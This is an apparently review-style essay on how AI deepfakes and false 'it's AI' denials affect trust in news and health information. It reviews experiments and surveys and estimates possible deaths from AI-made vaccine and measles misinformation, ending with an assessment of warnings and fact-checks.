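Real viewers probably rely more on whom they already support. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a recording, shared in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief supposedly discussed military operations with a deputy. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. Many commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3% of the comments suggested it might be AI, and most of the distrust came from people whose politics conflicted with the story. Similarly, in experiments described in WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, party loyalty affected how people judged authentic videos more than how they judged deepfakes.

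### Five experiments with political scandals

Schiff and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories as fake. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some watched a short video, and others read a text version based on its transcript. The researchers then showed participants either a response they had written themselves and attributed to the politician or, in most of the experiments, no response. Afterwards, they told everyone about the deception.

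The false responses used two strategies, which Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty and oppositional rallying. Informational uncertainty suggests that nobody can tell what is true any more. Oppositional rallying blames political opponents for the story so that supporters will defend the politician. The researchers expected informational uncertainty to work best on independents, and oppositional rallying to work best on people from the politician's own party.

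Both strategies worked against written stories. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised that score by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said that they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim of misinformation. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the false claims reduced opposition from 58% to about 49%.

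The pattern across parties did not match the two proposed mechanisms well. Attacking opponents raised support most among people from the politician's own party (0.28 standard deviations), but it also raised support among people from the other party (0.17). The appeal to uncertainty raised support no more among independents than among the politician's own party. The statements clearly affected people's answers, but the experiments do not establish why.

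Support also differs from belief. A voter may doubt the denial and still like a politician who fights back, whereas Tomas would boil his water only if he thought the notice might be real. For health, the share of people who believed the story is therefore more relevant. In the earlier experiments, the denials had no significant effect on belief. For the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed the story, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. This is decent evidence that a denial can make people doubt a true written story, but it comes from only one of the five experiments.

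In a third experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared claiming misinformation with two older responses, an apology and a plain denial. Claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference could easily be due to chance. Liars could always deny what they had said, so the experiment does not show that the spread of fakes has made lying more rewarding. The researchers note that plain denials may also have become more effective, but their data cannot show whether this has happened.

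### Why video was harder to deny

Schiff and colleagues tested each strategy against video evidence in February 2021 and November 2022, and the claims produced no significant gain in support in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the attack on opponents in 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

That exception may be an early sign of change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, so the claim might have become more plausible. But the 2022 experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different company to recruit participants. The appeal to uncertainty, which should have gained most from greater awareness of deepfakes, still had no effect.

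The wording may also partly explain why the denials failed against video. Politicians in the video groups called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, while those in the text groups only called the story false and misleading.

If people do not believe denials of video, they may also doubt honest ones. Someone used a fake video of David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool professor, to sell probiotics, and he needed viewers to believe it was fake. Schiff and colleagues note that public figures in his position may not get a "truth-teller's dividend" either.

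Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, again tested false claims of fakery against video and got a different result. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a statement that the video was a deepfake or an apology, and rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged about 1.2 points higher after the false deepfake claim than after the apology.

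The 1.2-point difference is large, but much of it may come from the apology hurting the politician. A politician who says sorry for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, and the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. The researchers estimated that only 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people thinking the video was fake. The deepfake claim did make people doubt the video, though, raising its average rating by about 0.9 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated).

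People who had read the apology also had doubts. They rated one of the two videos at 4.09, almost exactly "undecided", although the politician had just admitted it was real. The researchers had defined deepfakes for everyone before asking, which might have made people suspicious. If so, a label or a news report might do the same.

Convincing AI video has become much more widely available since early 2024, so even this experiment may underestimate how believable the claim is now. But its participants had probably never heard of the politicians, and people may be slower to accept a lie from a politician they know and dislike.

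### What a fact-check did, and trust in the media

In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's false claim with a fact-check that rejected it, and this removed the gain in support. But that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from chance, so there was little to remove. Participants also saw the correction immediately, while a real one may arrive days later or never reach the same people.

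The researchers had expected politicians' false claims to lower trust in the media generally. They found no such effect for either strategy, and neither did Grohmann and colleagues. Trust may have had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no response said they trusted the media. Exposure to a single claim also cannot show what years of such claims would do. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but probably because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

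### Knowing about fakes and trusting the news

Awareness of fakes might lower trust even when no one dismisses real evidence as fake. In 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick tested this with a deepfake of Barack Obama. People who saw it were more likely to feel uncertain than to be misled, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. Grohmann and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a weak negative correlation (−0.20) between thinking the video was manipulated and trusting the media.

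Neither result shows that doubt causes distrust. The researchers could assign people to watch a video but not to feel uncertain about it. People who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to suspect a fake.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that avoids this problem and measures behaviour. In February and March 2025, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung invited its readers to take a quiz, and 17,199 did, nearly all of them subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half had to say in which countries similar pictures had been taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, compared with 88% on the geography quiz.

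The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in all six of the news sources and platforms the survey asked about, from public television to TikTok. Trust fell by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations per source, and the 2025 version of the paper reports a fall of 0.1 in trust in news overall. The quiz also lowered readers' average trust rating for the Süddeutsche Zeitung by about 0.02, from 2.91 out of 3 in the comparison group.

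Yet over the next three days, their daily visits to the newspaper were 2.5% higher than those of people who had taken the other quiz, though the gap shrank to about 1.5% over two weeks. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage. Readers then trust the newspaper slightly less than before, but it becomes more valuable compared with other sources.

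If the same were true of health, people worried about fakes might consult their doctor or health service more, even while believing each statement slightly less. The experiment only modestly supports this. The participants paid for a serious newspaper and trusted it almost completely, and the increase in visits came from those who already read it most. The lightest readers did not visit more. A patient who sees the same doctor every few months might respond like a heavy reader, but someone without a doctor has no obvious trusted source to turn to.

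The worry may not last, either. In a smaller follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, the quiz no longer had a detectable effect on concern about misinformation. By then, many people in the comparison group had probably seen plenty of AI pictures elsewhere.

### Advice from a nurse and from a chatbot

People who trust their doctor less may trust other sources of advice more. In July 2025 Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults three conversations in which somebody asked for health advice about cholesterol, chest discomfort or freezing eggs. They told each participant that the advice came from either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

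On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the cholesterol and chest advice at 3.53 when they thought it came from a human nurse, 3.13 from an AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. The researchers also measured scepticism about medicine by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. Landrum and colleagues suggest that AI may redistribute trust in health advice instead of lowering it uniformly.

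The evidence that trust is being redistributed from nurses to machines is weak. The correlation between scepticism and the AI nurse's perceived competence was 0.18, so scepticism accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. For the human nurse's competence, the correlation was −0.08, which could be due to chance. Scepticism had no clear link with ratings of ChatGPT's competence, even though ChatGPT is a real product and the AI nurse was invented for the experiment. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need repeating. A single survey also can't show whether anybody's trust has moved.

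Some participants read accurate advice that went against common expectations, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. They rated it 0.34 points less credible than advice that matched expectations, a reduction about as large as the one for advice that came from a machine. For the chest discomfort, where a mistake could be fatal, the reduction was 0.48 points.

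People seem to judge whether a video is real by whether its content sounds plausible. In the experiments that WashU describes, 89% of participants correctly identified a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% identified one in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about taxes. Rejecting whatever sounds odd protects people against wild fabrications, but it can also lead them to reject true information that is surprising. For example, boiling water concentrates some chemical pollutants, but residents might doubt a genuine notice telling them not to boil it, since the advice contradicts what most of them have learned.

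### Trust in American doctors since 2020

Trust in American doctors has fallen sharply, but the decline alone does not show that AI is partly responsible. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed 24 rounds of an online survey with 443,455 participants. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, with declines in every social group they examined.

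The timing rules AI out as the main cause. *Is There a Crisis of Trust in Science and Medicine?* (Esty, 2025) reports that, in the same series of surveys, the share had already fallen to 57% by January 2022, before ChatGPT or the popular image generators existed. It was 42% by spring and summer 2023, according to Perlis and colleagues' unweighted figures. About 29 points of the 31-point fall had therefore happened while convincing AI video was still rare. The share was still just over 40% in April 2025, after two years in which AI media spread quickly.

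Trust in doctors and hospitals fell about 15 points between January 2022 and the middle of 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the survey question also changed during this period. Until August 2022 the researchers asked whether people trusted doctors and hospitals to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards whether they trusted them "to do what is right". When the researchers asked 4,001 people both questions, the answers were strongly correlated (0.76). People who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to the other, but the new wording could still have lowered everyone's answers, since someone might trust a hospital to handle an epidemic but not to send a fair bill.

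April 2020 was also an unusually high starting point. Perlis and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who thought doctors had high ethical standards jumped from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, so some of the later fall was this early pandemic boost wearing off. There had also been a slower decline for decades. According to *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking*, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running medicine fell by about 13 points between 1990 and 2022, to 33%.

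When Perlis and colleagues asked people with little or no trust for their reasons, 35% of the 200 answers they analysed were about doctors putting money before patients, and 27.5% were about poor care or negligence. Fake media was not among the main themes. In his interview with Esty, Perlis blames much of the fall in trust on misinformation, and on officials who made very definite statements that they later had to withdraw. But he means misinformation that spread during the pandemic, when people were writing nearly all of it.

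Other surveys asked about people's own doctors, and trust in them is much higher. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 87% of Americans were confident that their own provider gave trustworthy public health information, almost the same as in 2023 and 2024. Advisory Board's *See how American trust in healthcare is falling, in 5 charts* (2025) describes KFF polls that found a fall from 93% in June 2023 to 85% in January 2025. The questions differ, and sampling error could partly explain either trend.

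| What people said | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust doctors and hospitals "a lot" (Perlis and colleagues; Esty) | 71.5% (April) | 57% (January) | 42% (spring and summer) | 40.1% (January) | just over 40% (April 2025) |
| Confident in their own provider (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | – | – | 87–90% | 88% (September) | 87% (August 2026) |
| Trust their own doctor a great deal or a fair amount (KFF, in Advisory Board) | – | – | 93% (June) | – | 85% (January 2025) |
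| Confident in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CDC (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | – | – | – | 72% (September) | 61% (August 2026) |

Only the last row, confidence in the CDC (the main federal public health agency), shows a large fall while AI video was becoming common. Confidence in the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health fell by similar amounts. These declines happened mostly during 2025, coinciding with a new administration, a new health secretary and the dismissal of the CDC's director. In September 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that the decline came mainly from Democrats. If AI fakes had made people doubt health information in general, we would expect doubt to grow in both parties and to extend to people's own doctors.

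These figures do not prove that AI has had no effect, because confidence might have recovered after the pandemic if AI media had not appeared. There are signs that a recovery had started. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* reports that high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in February 2020 to 56% in 2022 and was 60% in 2024, a rise small enough to be chance. Confidence in people's own doctors rose significantly between 2022 and 2024. But chatbots and image generators were spreading during the recovery, so they evidently did not prevent it.

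The fall in trust still matters for health, whatever caused it. In the 2023 surveys, 85.7% of people who trusted doctors and hospitals a lot had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 67.6% of everyone else. If trust caused the whole 18-point gap, vaccination would fall by about 0.18 points for each percentage point of the population that stopped trusting doctors a lot. The true figure is probably lower, because confounders explain some of the gap. When Perlis and colleagues adjusted for trust in scientists and in other people, the link between trust in doctors and vaccination became much weaker but did not disappear.

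### When the true information is a health warning

None of these experiments showed people a genuine health warning, told them it was AI-made, and measured whether they ignored it. The closest real event that Schiff and colleagues describe happened in Gabon, where an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. This shows that people can act on such a suspicion, but the soldiers may have been looking for a reason to attempt a coup.

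Suppose a newspaper in a town of 10,000 publishes a leaked report that the water is contaminated, and the water company falsely says that AI wrote the report. If belief in the story fell from 44% to 36%, as it did in the last experiment by Schiff and colleagues, 800 fewer people would believe it. If all 800 kept drinking the water and one in twenty of them became ill, the lie would cause roughly 40 illnesses.

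That calculation probably overstates the harm, because people do not need to be sure of a warning to act on it. Someone who wrongly doubts a political scandal loses nothing, but someone who wrongly doubts a water notice may end up in hospital. A sensible person takes a precaution whenever

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the warning is true, L is the harm if it is true and she ignores it, and C is the cost of the precaution. If being ill for a week is 50 times as bad as the nuisance of boiling water, she should boil it if she thinks there is even a 2% chance that the notice is genuine. A claim that AI wrote the notice might lower p from 90% to 45% without changing what she does. Tomas would have had to be almost certain that the video was fake, or not to have thought about the risk at all.

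Doubt should do more harm when the precaution is expensive or frightening. A patient may hear that a regulator has found a dangerous fault in her heart medicine. If the warning is fake, stopping the medicine may be riskier than continuing it. She has good reason to wait until she is fairly sure, so a modest loss of trust could change her decision. She can also phone her doctor or pharmacist, and whether the doubt harms her then depends on how quickly someone she trusts can confirm a real warning.

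An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could show people genuine recall notices or outbreak alerts, add a comment saying "this is AI" for a random half, and record how many look up the notice, phone a pharmacist or say they would ignore it. Varying the cost of the precaution would show whether people weigh it as the formula assumes. To avoid leaving anyone with a false belief, the researchers could tell participants at the end that the warnings were genuine, as Schiff and colleagues did when they revealed their deception.

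## An estimate of the deaths that AI-made vaccine misinformation could cause

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the deaths that AI-made health misinformation has caused or could cause. This may be because the harm seldom leaves a record, as DeVerna and colleagues argue. The closest work is *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which assesses the potential harm of 112 items but does not count people who fell ill.

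Combining measurements of older misinformation with explicit assumptions about AI can still give a rough estimate. The American COVID-19 vaccination campaign of early 2021 is the best-measured case, so the estimate is of how many more people would die in a similar campaign if AI added to the misinformation people saw.

### The formula

Deaths = U × d × x × r × c × m × e

| Symbol | Meaning | Middle case | Basis |
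|---|---|---|---|
| U | Users of the platform | 233 million | Facebook's American users in early 2021 |
| d | Fall in vaccination intention per user from existing content | 2.28 percentage points | Facebook study, unflagged posts that cast doubt on the vaccine |
| x | Extra exposure due to AI, as a share of existing exposure | 10% | Assumption |
| r | Persuasiveness of AI-made content relative to existing content | 1 | Assumption |
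| c | Share of lost intentions that become missed vaccinations | 0.56 | 3 million out of 5.3 million in the Facebook study |
| m | Deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people in six months | 57 | Study of antivaccine tweets, February to August 2021 |
| e | Share of those deaths that the vaccine would have prevented | 0.94 | Same study |

Multiplying the first two inputs (233 million × 2.28%) gives 5.3 million people who lost the intention to be vaccinated because of content made without AI. If AI adds 10% more content of the same kind, and it is equally persuasive, another 530,000 people lose that intention. A little over half of them, about 300,000, then miss a vaccination. About 170 of those 300,000 would die of COVID-19 over six months, and the vaccine would have saved about 160 of them.

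The formula multiplies its inputs, so a change in any one of them changes the result in proportion. If the virus were ten times as deadly, the estimate would be 1,600 deaths instead of 160.

### The two assumptions about AI

Nobody has measured x or r for vaccine posts. The European sample that Science Feedback collected in October 2025 gives the 10% some indirect support, though its posts covered many subjects besides vaccines. AI images or video appeared in 7% of the misinformation that people saw on Facebook and 24% on TikTok. If AI makes a share s of all misinformation, and none of it replaced older kinds, it has raised exposure by s / (1 − s), which is about 8% for Facebook and 32% for TikTok. Using 32% in the formula raises the middle case from 160 deaths to about 500.

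An r of 1 means an AI-made post shifts the average reader as far as an existing one. The experiments with GPT-3 suggested a range of 0.8 to 1.4 for written text, and a chatbot might reach about 2.1 if people chose to talk to it.

AI-made posts may also replace older misinformation instead of adding to it. The formula then gives no extra deaths, which is right only if the new posts are as persuasive as the old ones. To allow for replacement, x × r has to become

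x × r + s(r − 1)

where s is now the share of the old content that AI-made posts replace. Suppose AI replaces a quarter of the existing misinformation and adds nothing. If its posts are 1.4 times as persuasive, the expression equals 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and the result is again about 160 deaths. If they are only 0.8 times as persuasive, it equals −0.05, and AI would prevent about 80 deaths by crowding out better propaganda.

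### Low and high cases

The 2.28-point effect may be the wrong starting point because much of it came from news reports, such as the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died. Using AI to create fake doctors does not increase the newspaper's readership. The low case therefore counts only posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, which lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 points per user. With 10% more exposure to these posts, the estimate is about 6,500 missed vaccinations and 4 deaths.

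The low case is probably too low, because fact-checkers flag only a small share of false content. Sites with a low credibility rating received 5.1% of the 2.7 billion views in the Facebook data, or about 0.59 views per user. If each view lowered intention to vaccinate by 1.5 points, as false claims did in the experiments that CIDRAP describes, intention would fall by 0.89 points per user. A 10% increase in such content would then cause about 60 deaths. This overstates the harm, because it assumes that every story on those sites was as harmful as a false claim about microchips.

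In the high case, AI doubles exposure to all vaccine-sceptical content, and AI-made posts are 1.5 times as persuasive. The result is 4.5 million missed vaccinations and 2,400 deaths. This case is extreme, because exposure seems unlikely to double in a few months when people have limited time to look at their phones.

| | Flagged posts only (low case) | Low-credibility sites | All vaccine-sceptical posts (middle case) | High case |
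|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in intention per user | 0.05 points | 0.89 points | 2.28 points | 2.28 points |
| Extra exposure due to AI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Relative persuasiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Missed vaccinations | 6,500 | 116,000 | 300,000 | 4.5 million |
| Deaths in six months | 4 | 60 | 160 | 2,400 |

All four columns are based only on links shared on one platform, so they leave out videos posted directly to it, which may be the kind of content that AI has changed most.

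### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | Deaths | High value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra exposure due to AI | 1% | 16 | 100% | 1,600 |
| Fall in intention per user | 0.05 points | 4 | 2.28 points | 160 |
| Deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated | 29 | 80 | 130 | 360 |
| Share of lost intentions that become missed vaccinations | 0.28 | 80 | 1 | 285 |
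| Relative persuasiveness | 0.8 | 130 | 2.1 | 335 |
| Vaccine effectiveness | 0.80 | 135 | 1 | 170 |

Extra exposure affects the estimate most, by a factor of 100, because nobody has measured it and its plausible range is wide. It could be as low as 1% if most AI-made posts go unread, as Simon, Altay and Mercier expected. The fall in intention has the second-largest effect, a factor of 46, largely because of disagreement about which posts count as misinformation.

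Researchers have run the most experiments on persuasiveness, but it changes the estimated number of deaths by a factor of less than three. Even a chatbot twice as persuasive as a human writer would add fewer deaths than a rise in extra exposure from 10% to 32%. Counting how many people see AI-made vaccine posts that they would not otherwise have seen would therefore narrow the estimate much more than further experiments on persuasion.

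The Canadian simulation implies the higher death rate of 130. The lower rate is half the American figure and might suit a campaign whose posts reached mostly younger people.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only people who missed a vaccination themselves, although some of them would infect others. With the infection rates in *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths*, the 300,000 missed vaccinations in the middle case lead to about 10,700 extra confirmed cases. If each case infected 0.8 other people on average, each original case would lead to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 cases in total, including itself. Deaths could then approach 800, though many of the people infected later would be vaccinated and less likely to die.

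When each case infects one or more others, the chain of infection does not die out on its own, so estimating its size requires a full epidemic model. DeVerna and colleagues' simulation is such a model, but its worst case is too extreme to give a realistic multiplier.

The six-month limit leaves out deaths in later waves, and the formula doesn't account for people who changed their minds and got vaccinated that summer. The first omission would matter more in a pandemic whose worst wave came late.

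Misinformation about other illnesses could cause more deaths. A cancer patient who gives up chemotherapy for a folk remedy runs a far higher risk of death than a healthy person who skips a COVID-19 vaccine. The formula could in principle cover such patients, but it would need the number who give up chemotherapy after seeing a false video, which nobody has measured.

Chatbots can give people false information directly, without anyone posting it online. About 80 million American adults consult a chatbot about their health at least once a month. If bad advice killed one in a million of them each year, that would be 80 deaths. The true rate could be higher or lower, and good advice may save more people than bad advice kills.

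AI could cause more missed vaccinations and deaths than in the middle case by reducing trust in doctors. If the link between that trust and vaccination in the American surveys were entirely causal, and AI caused one more adult in a hundred to lose a high level of trust in doctors, vaccination would fall by 0.18 percentage points. Among 270 million adults, that is about 490,000 missed vaccinations and 260 deaths. But confounders probably explain some of the link, and no study has isolated AI's part in the decline of trust.

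### Measles and the threshold for an epidemic

COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 was a single campaign in a population with little immunity. Childhood vaccination differs because most Americans are already immune to measles, and a small fall in coverage can determine whether the virus spreads or dies out.

In a population with no immunity, one measles patient infects somewhere between 10 and 20 people. Take 12, the value that researchers at Stanford University used, and suppose that two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine protect 97% of the children who get them. If people mix at random, the average number that each patient infects is

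12 × (1 − 0.97 × coverage)

According to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026), coverage among American kindergarteners was 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year and 92.4% in 2025–2026. The formula gives 0.92 for 2019–2020 and 1.24 for 2025–2026. An outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1 and grows when it is above 1, so a fall of 2.8 percentage points was enough for this age group to cross the threshold. The real threshold is less sharp because protection varies among older Americans and people do not mix at random.

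Kiang, Bubar and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, simulated the spread of measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria over 25 years. They gave each simulated American an age, a state and an immunity status, and let travellers bring infections from abroad. They ran each scenario 2,000 times (AJMC, *Falling Vaccine Coverage Threatens a Surge in Preventable Diseases*, 2025) and checked the model against the CDC's reported case counts.

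| Change in MMR vaccination | Measles cases over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 5% increase | 5,800 |
| No change from the 2004–2023 average | 851,300 |
| 5% decline | 5.7 million |
| 10% decline | 11.1 million |
| 25% decline | 26.9 million |

With no change in vaccination, measles became endemic (continuously circulating) in 83% of the simulations, after about 21 years on average. In that scenario, the model gave 2,550 deaths, nearly all from measles, or about three for every 1,000 cases. The uncertainty interval for cases in that scenario ran from 381,300 to 1.3 million.

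### AI's possible share of the measles deaths

For declines of up to 5%, each 1% fall in vaccination adds about 970,000 cases and 2,900 deaths over 25 years. The only other number needed to estimate AI's effect is how much AI-made misinformation lowers vaccination, and there are two ways to guess it.

One way to estimate the deaths is to use the Italian study by Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti, in which a rise of 10 percentage points in antivaccine sentiment on Twitter lowered MMR coverage by 0.43 points. If AI raised that sentiment by one point and kept it there, coverage would fall by about 0.04 points. The American model would then give about 45,000 more cases and 135 more deaths over 25 years, or about five deaths a year. A lasting rise of 10 points would mean about 54 deaths a year.

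The other approach is to start from the fall in American coverage since 2019. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, attribute the worldwide decline in vaccination to disruption during the pandemic, poor access and hesitancy, so misinformation can explain only part of it. AI can explain even less, because coverage among American kindergarteners had, according to AJMC, already fallen below 93% soon after the pandemic. That leaves a fall of about half a percentage point for the years in which AI-made media became common. Assuming the loss lasts, the model gives about six deaths a year if AI caused a tenth of that half-point and 63 if it caused all of it.

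The two methods agree closely, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both rely on a guess about AI's share. Coverage might also have recovered after the pandemic without AI, in which case AI's effect could be larger than half a point.

### How far to trust the measles model

Matthew Ferrari, who directs an infectious disease centre at Pennsylvania State University, called the scenarios "enormously pessimistic" in Scientific American's *See the Dramatic Consequences of Vaccination Rates Teetering on a ‘Knife’s Edge’*. The model assumes that vaccination drops at once and stays low, though parents may rush to vaccinate when measles reaches their town, and it leaves out emergency vaccination by health departments. But it also leaves out spread between states, which makes its outbreaks smaller.

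A model from the Yale School of Public Health gives much lower numbers over a shorter period. CIDRAP's *2025 measles resurgence carries estimated $244 million price tag* reports that the model projects 17,232 cases and 36 deaths in 2030 if coverage among young children falls by one point a year for five years, compared with five deaths a year at the 2025 rate. That is 31 extra deaths for a five-point fall, or about six for each point. A half-point fall would then cause about three extra deaths in 2030, rather than 63.

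Much of the difference is probably due to the periods the estimates cover. A child who misses the vaccine can still catch measles ten years later, so the number of unprotected children grows over time, and the Stanford model's annual average includes the later decades, when that number is higher. The Stanford figures are a better guide to the eventual harm if coverage never recovers, while the Yale figures are a better guide to the next few years.

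Measles has so far returned faster than the Stanford model predicted. The United States lost its elimination status on 17 November 2026, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026), less than two years after the study appeared. By then, the CDC had counted 5,412 cases that year, and states had reported 10 deaths.

Ten deaths among 5,412 cases is a little under two per 1,000, fewer than the three per 1,000 the model would suggest. Contagion Live reports that the CDC's official count was only six, after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked it not to include state-reported deaths. Pennsylvania, which reported seven of the ten, counts anyone with confirmed measles who dies within 30 days of the first symptoms, unless the cause was unrelated. Whichever count is right, AI-made misinformation cannot have caused more than about ten measles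 deaths in the United States in 2026, and it probably caused far fewer.

National averages also don't show where a missed dose does most damage. Kumar and Lo note that fewer than 1% of American counties had 20 or more measles cases in 2025. Suppose 20 parents in a school of 400 children refuse the MMR vaccine, so coverage falls from 97% to 92%. Under the formula above, each patient then infects an average of 1.3 children instead of 0.7, and an outbreak can take hold. If the same 20 refusals were spread over 20 such schools, coverage in each would fall by only a quarter of a point, and each patient would infect fewer than 0.75 children on average. A false video that circulates among the parents of one school could therefore make more children ill than one that persuades the same number of parents across the country. AI makes it cheap to produce a video in one community's own language.

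## What reduces the harm

The estimate of deaths depended much more on how many extra people see a falsehood than on how persuasive it is. Yet researchers have mostly tested ways to protect people who are already looking at a falsehood. They can put a warning or a correction into an online survey, but only a platform can change what its users see.

### Warning people about AI

Most prebunking teaches people to recognise a misleading technique, such as quoting a fake expert. Another approach is to discredit AI as a source before people read anything it wrote. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 American adults. The researchers used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich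 eventually benefit everyone. They avoided health topics because a misleading health article could have harmed the participants.

In the first experiment, before reading the article, some people read a short passage about how AI repeats human biases and makes things up. Others saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but its readers agreed with the article's claims roughly as much as people who had read no warning. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on trust or agreement. Crediting the article to ChatGPT rather than to an invented human author also made no significant difference.

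The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics, and some participants read a 77-word correction afterwards. Based on the published test statistics, the article raised agreement with its claims by about 0.85 standard deviations. A longer warning beforehand reduced this effect by 0.25 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the correction reduced it by 0.36. Together they reduced it by about 0.65, roughly the sum of the two.

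Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination removed the article's influence entirely. The averages suggest that about a quarter remained, but with only about 100 people per group, the experiment could not distinguish an effect that small from zero.

Participants may have distrusted the article without knowing enough economics to see what was wrong with it. Similarly, a patient who knows that AI invents studies may still be unable to tell whether a particular vaccine study exists, so a correction has to supply the missing fact. The general correction in this experiment did not rebut each invented statistic, which may be why it worked less well than the average correction in earlier research.

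A general warning also lowers trust in good AI advice as well as bad. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants cards about the risks of language models, and others only a standard disclaimer. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specifically about health lowered it further. But the cards did not make people feel surer about when to rely on a chatbot.

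People who knew less about AI trusted it more at first, and the cards lowered their trust the most. Some participants shifted towards ordinary web search for medical questions but still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. The researchers measured how confident people felt but not the quality of their decisions, so the warning may have improved some decisions without the study detecting it. It may also have put people off helpful advice.

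### Corrections and belief in true claims

Warnings and corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for judging the news, news coverage of misinformation or, for comparison, posts without warnings or corrections. Participants then rated the accuracy of two false and three true statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

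The table gives the American results for the three interventions that significantly lowered belief in both kinds of statement.

| Intervention | Fall in belief in false statements | Fall in belief in true statements | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasised who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| News coverage of misinformation, with a note that it is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
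| News coverage of misinformation without that note | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The last row shows why researchers should measure discernment and not only belief in falsehoods. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false statements, but it reduced belief in true statements almost as much, and people became hardly any better at telling them apart. Measuring only belief in false statements would have made the coverage look like a success.

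In the American data, only the fact-checks produced a statistically significant improvement in discernment. A fact-check that focused on the claim instead of the person who made it lowered belief in false statements by 0.37 and had no significant effect on belief in true ones. In Poland, news coverage of misinformation worsened discernment.

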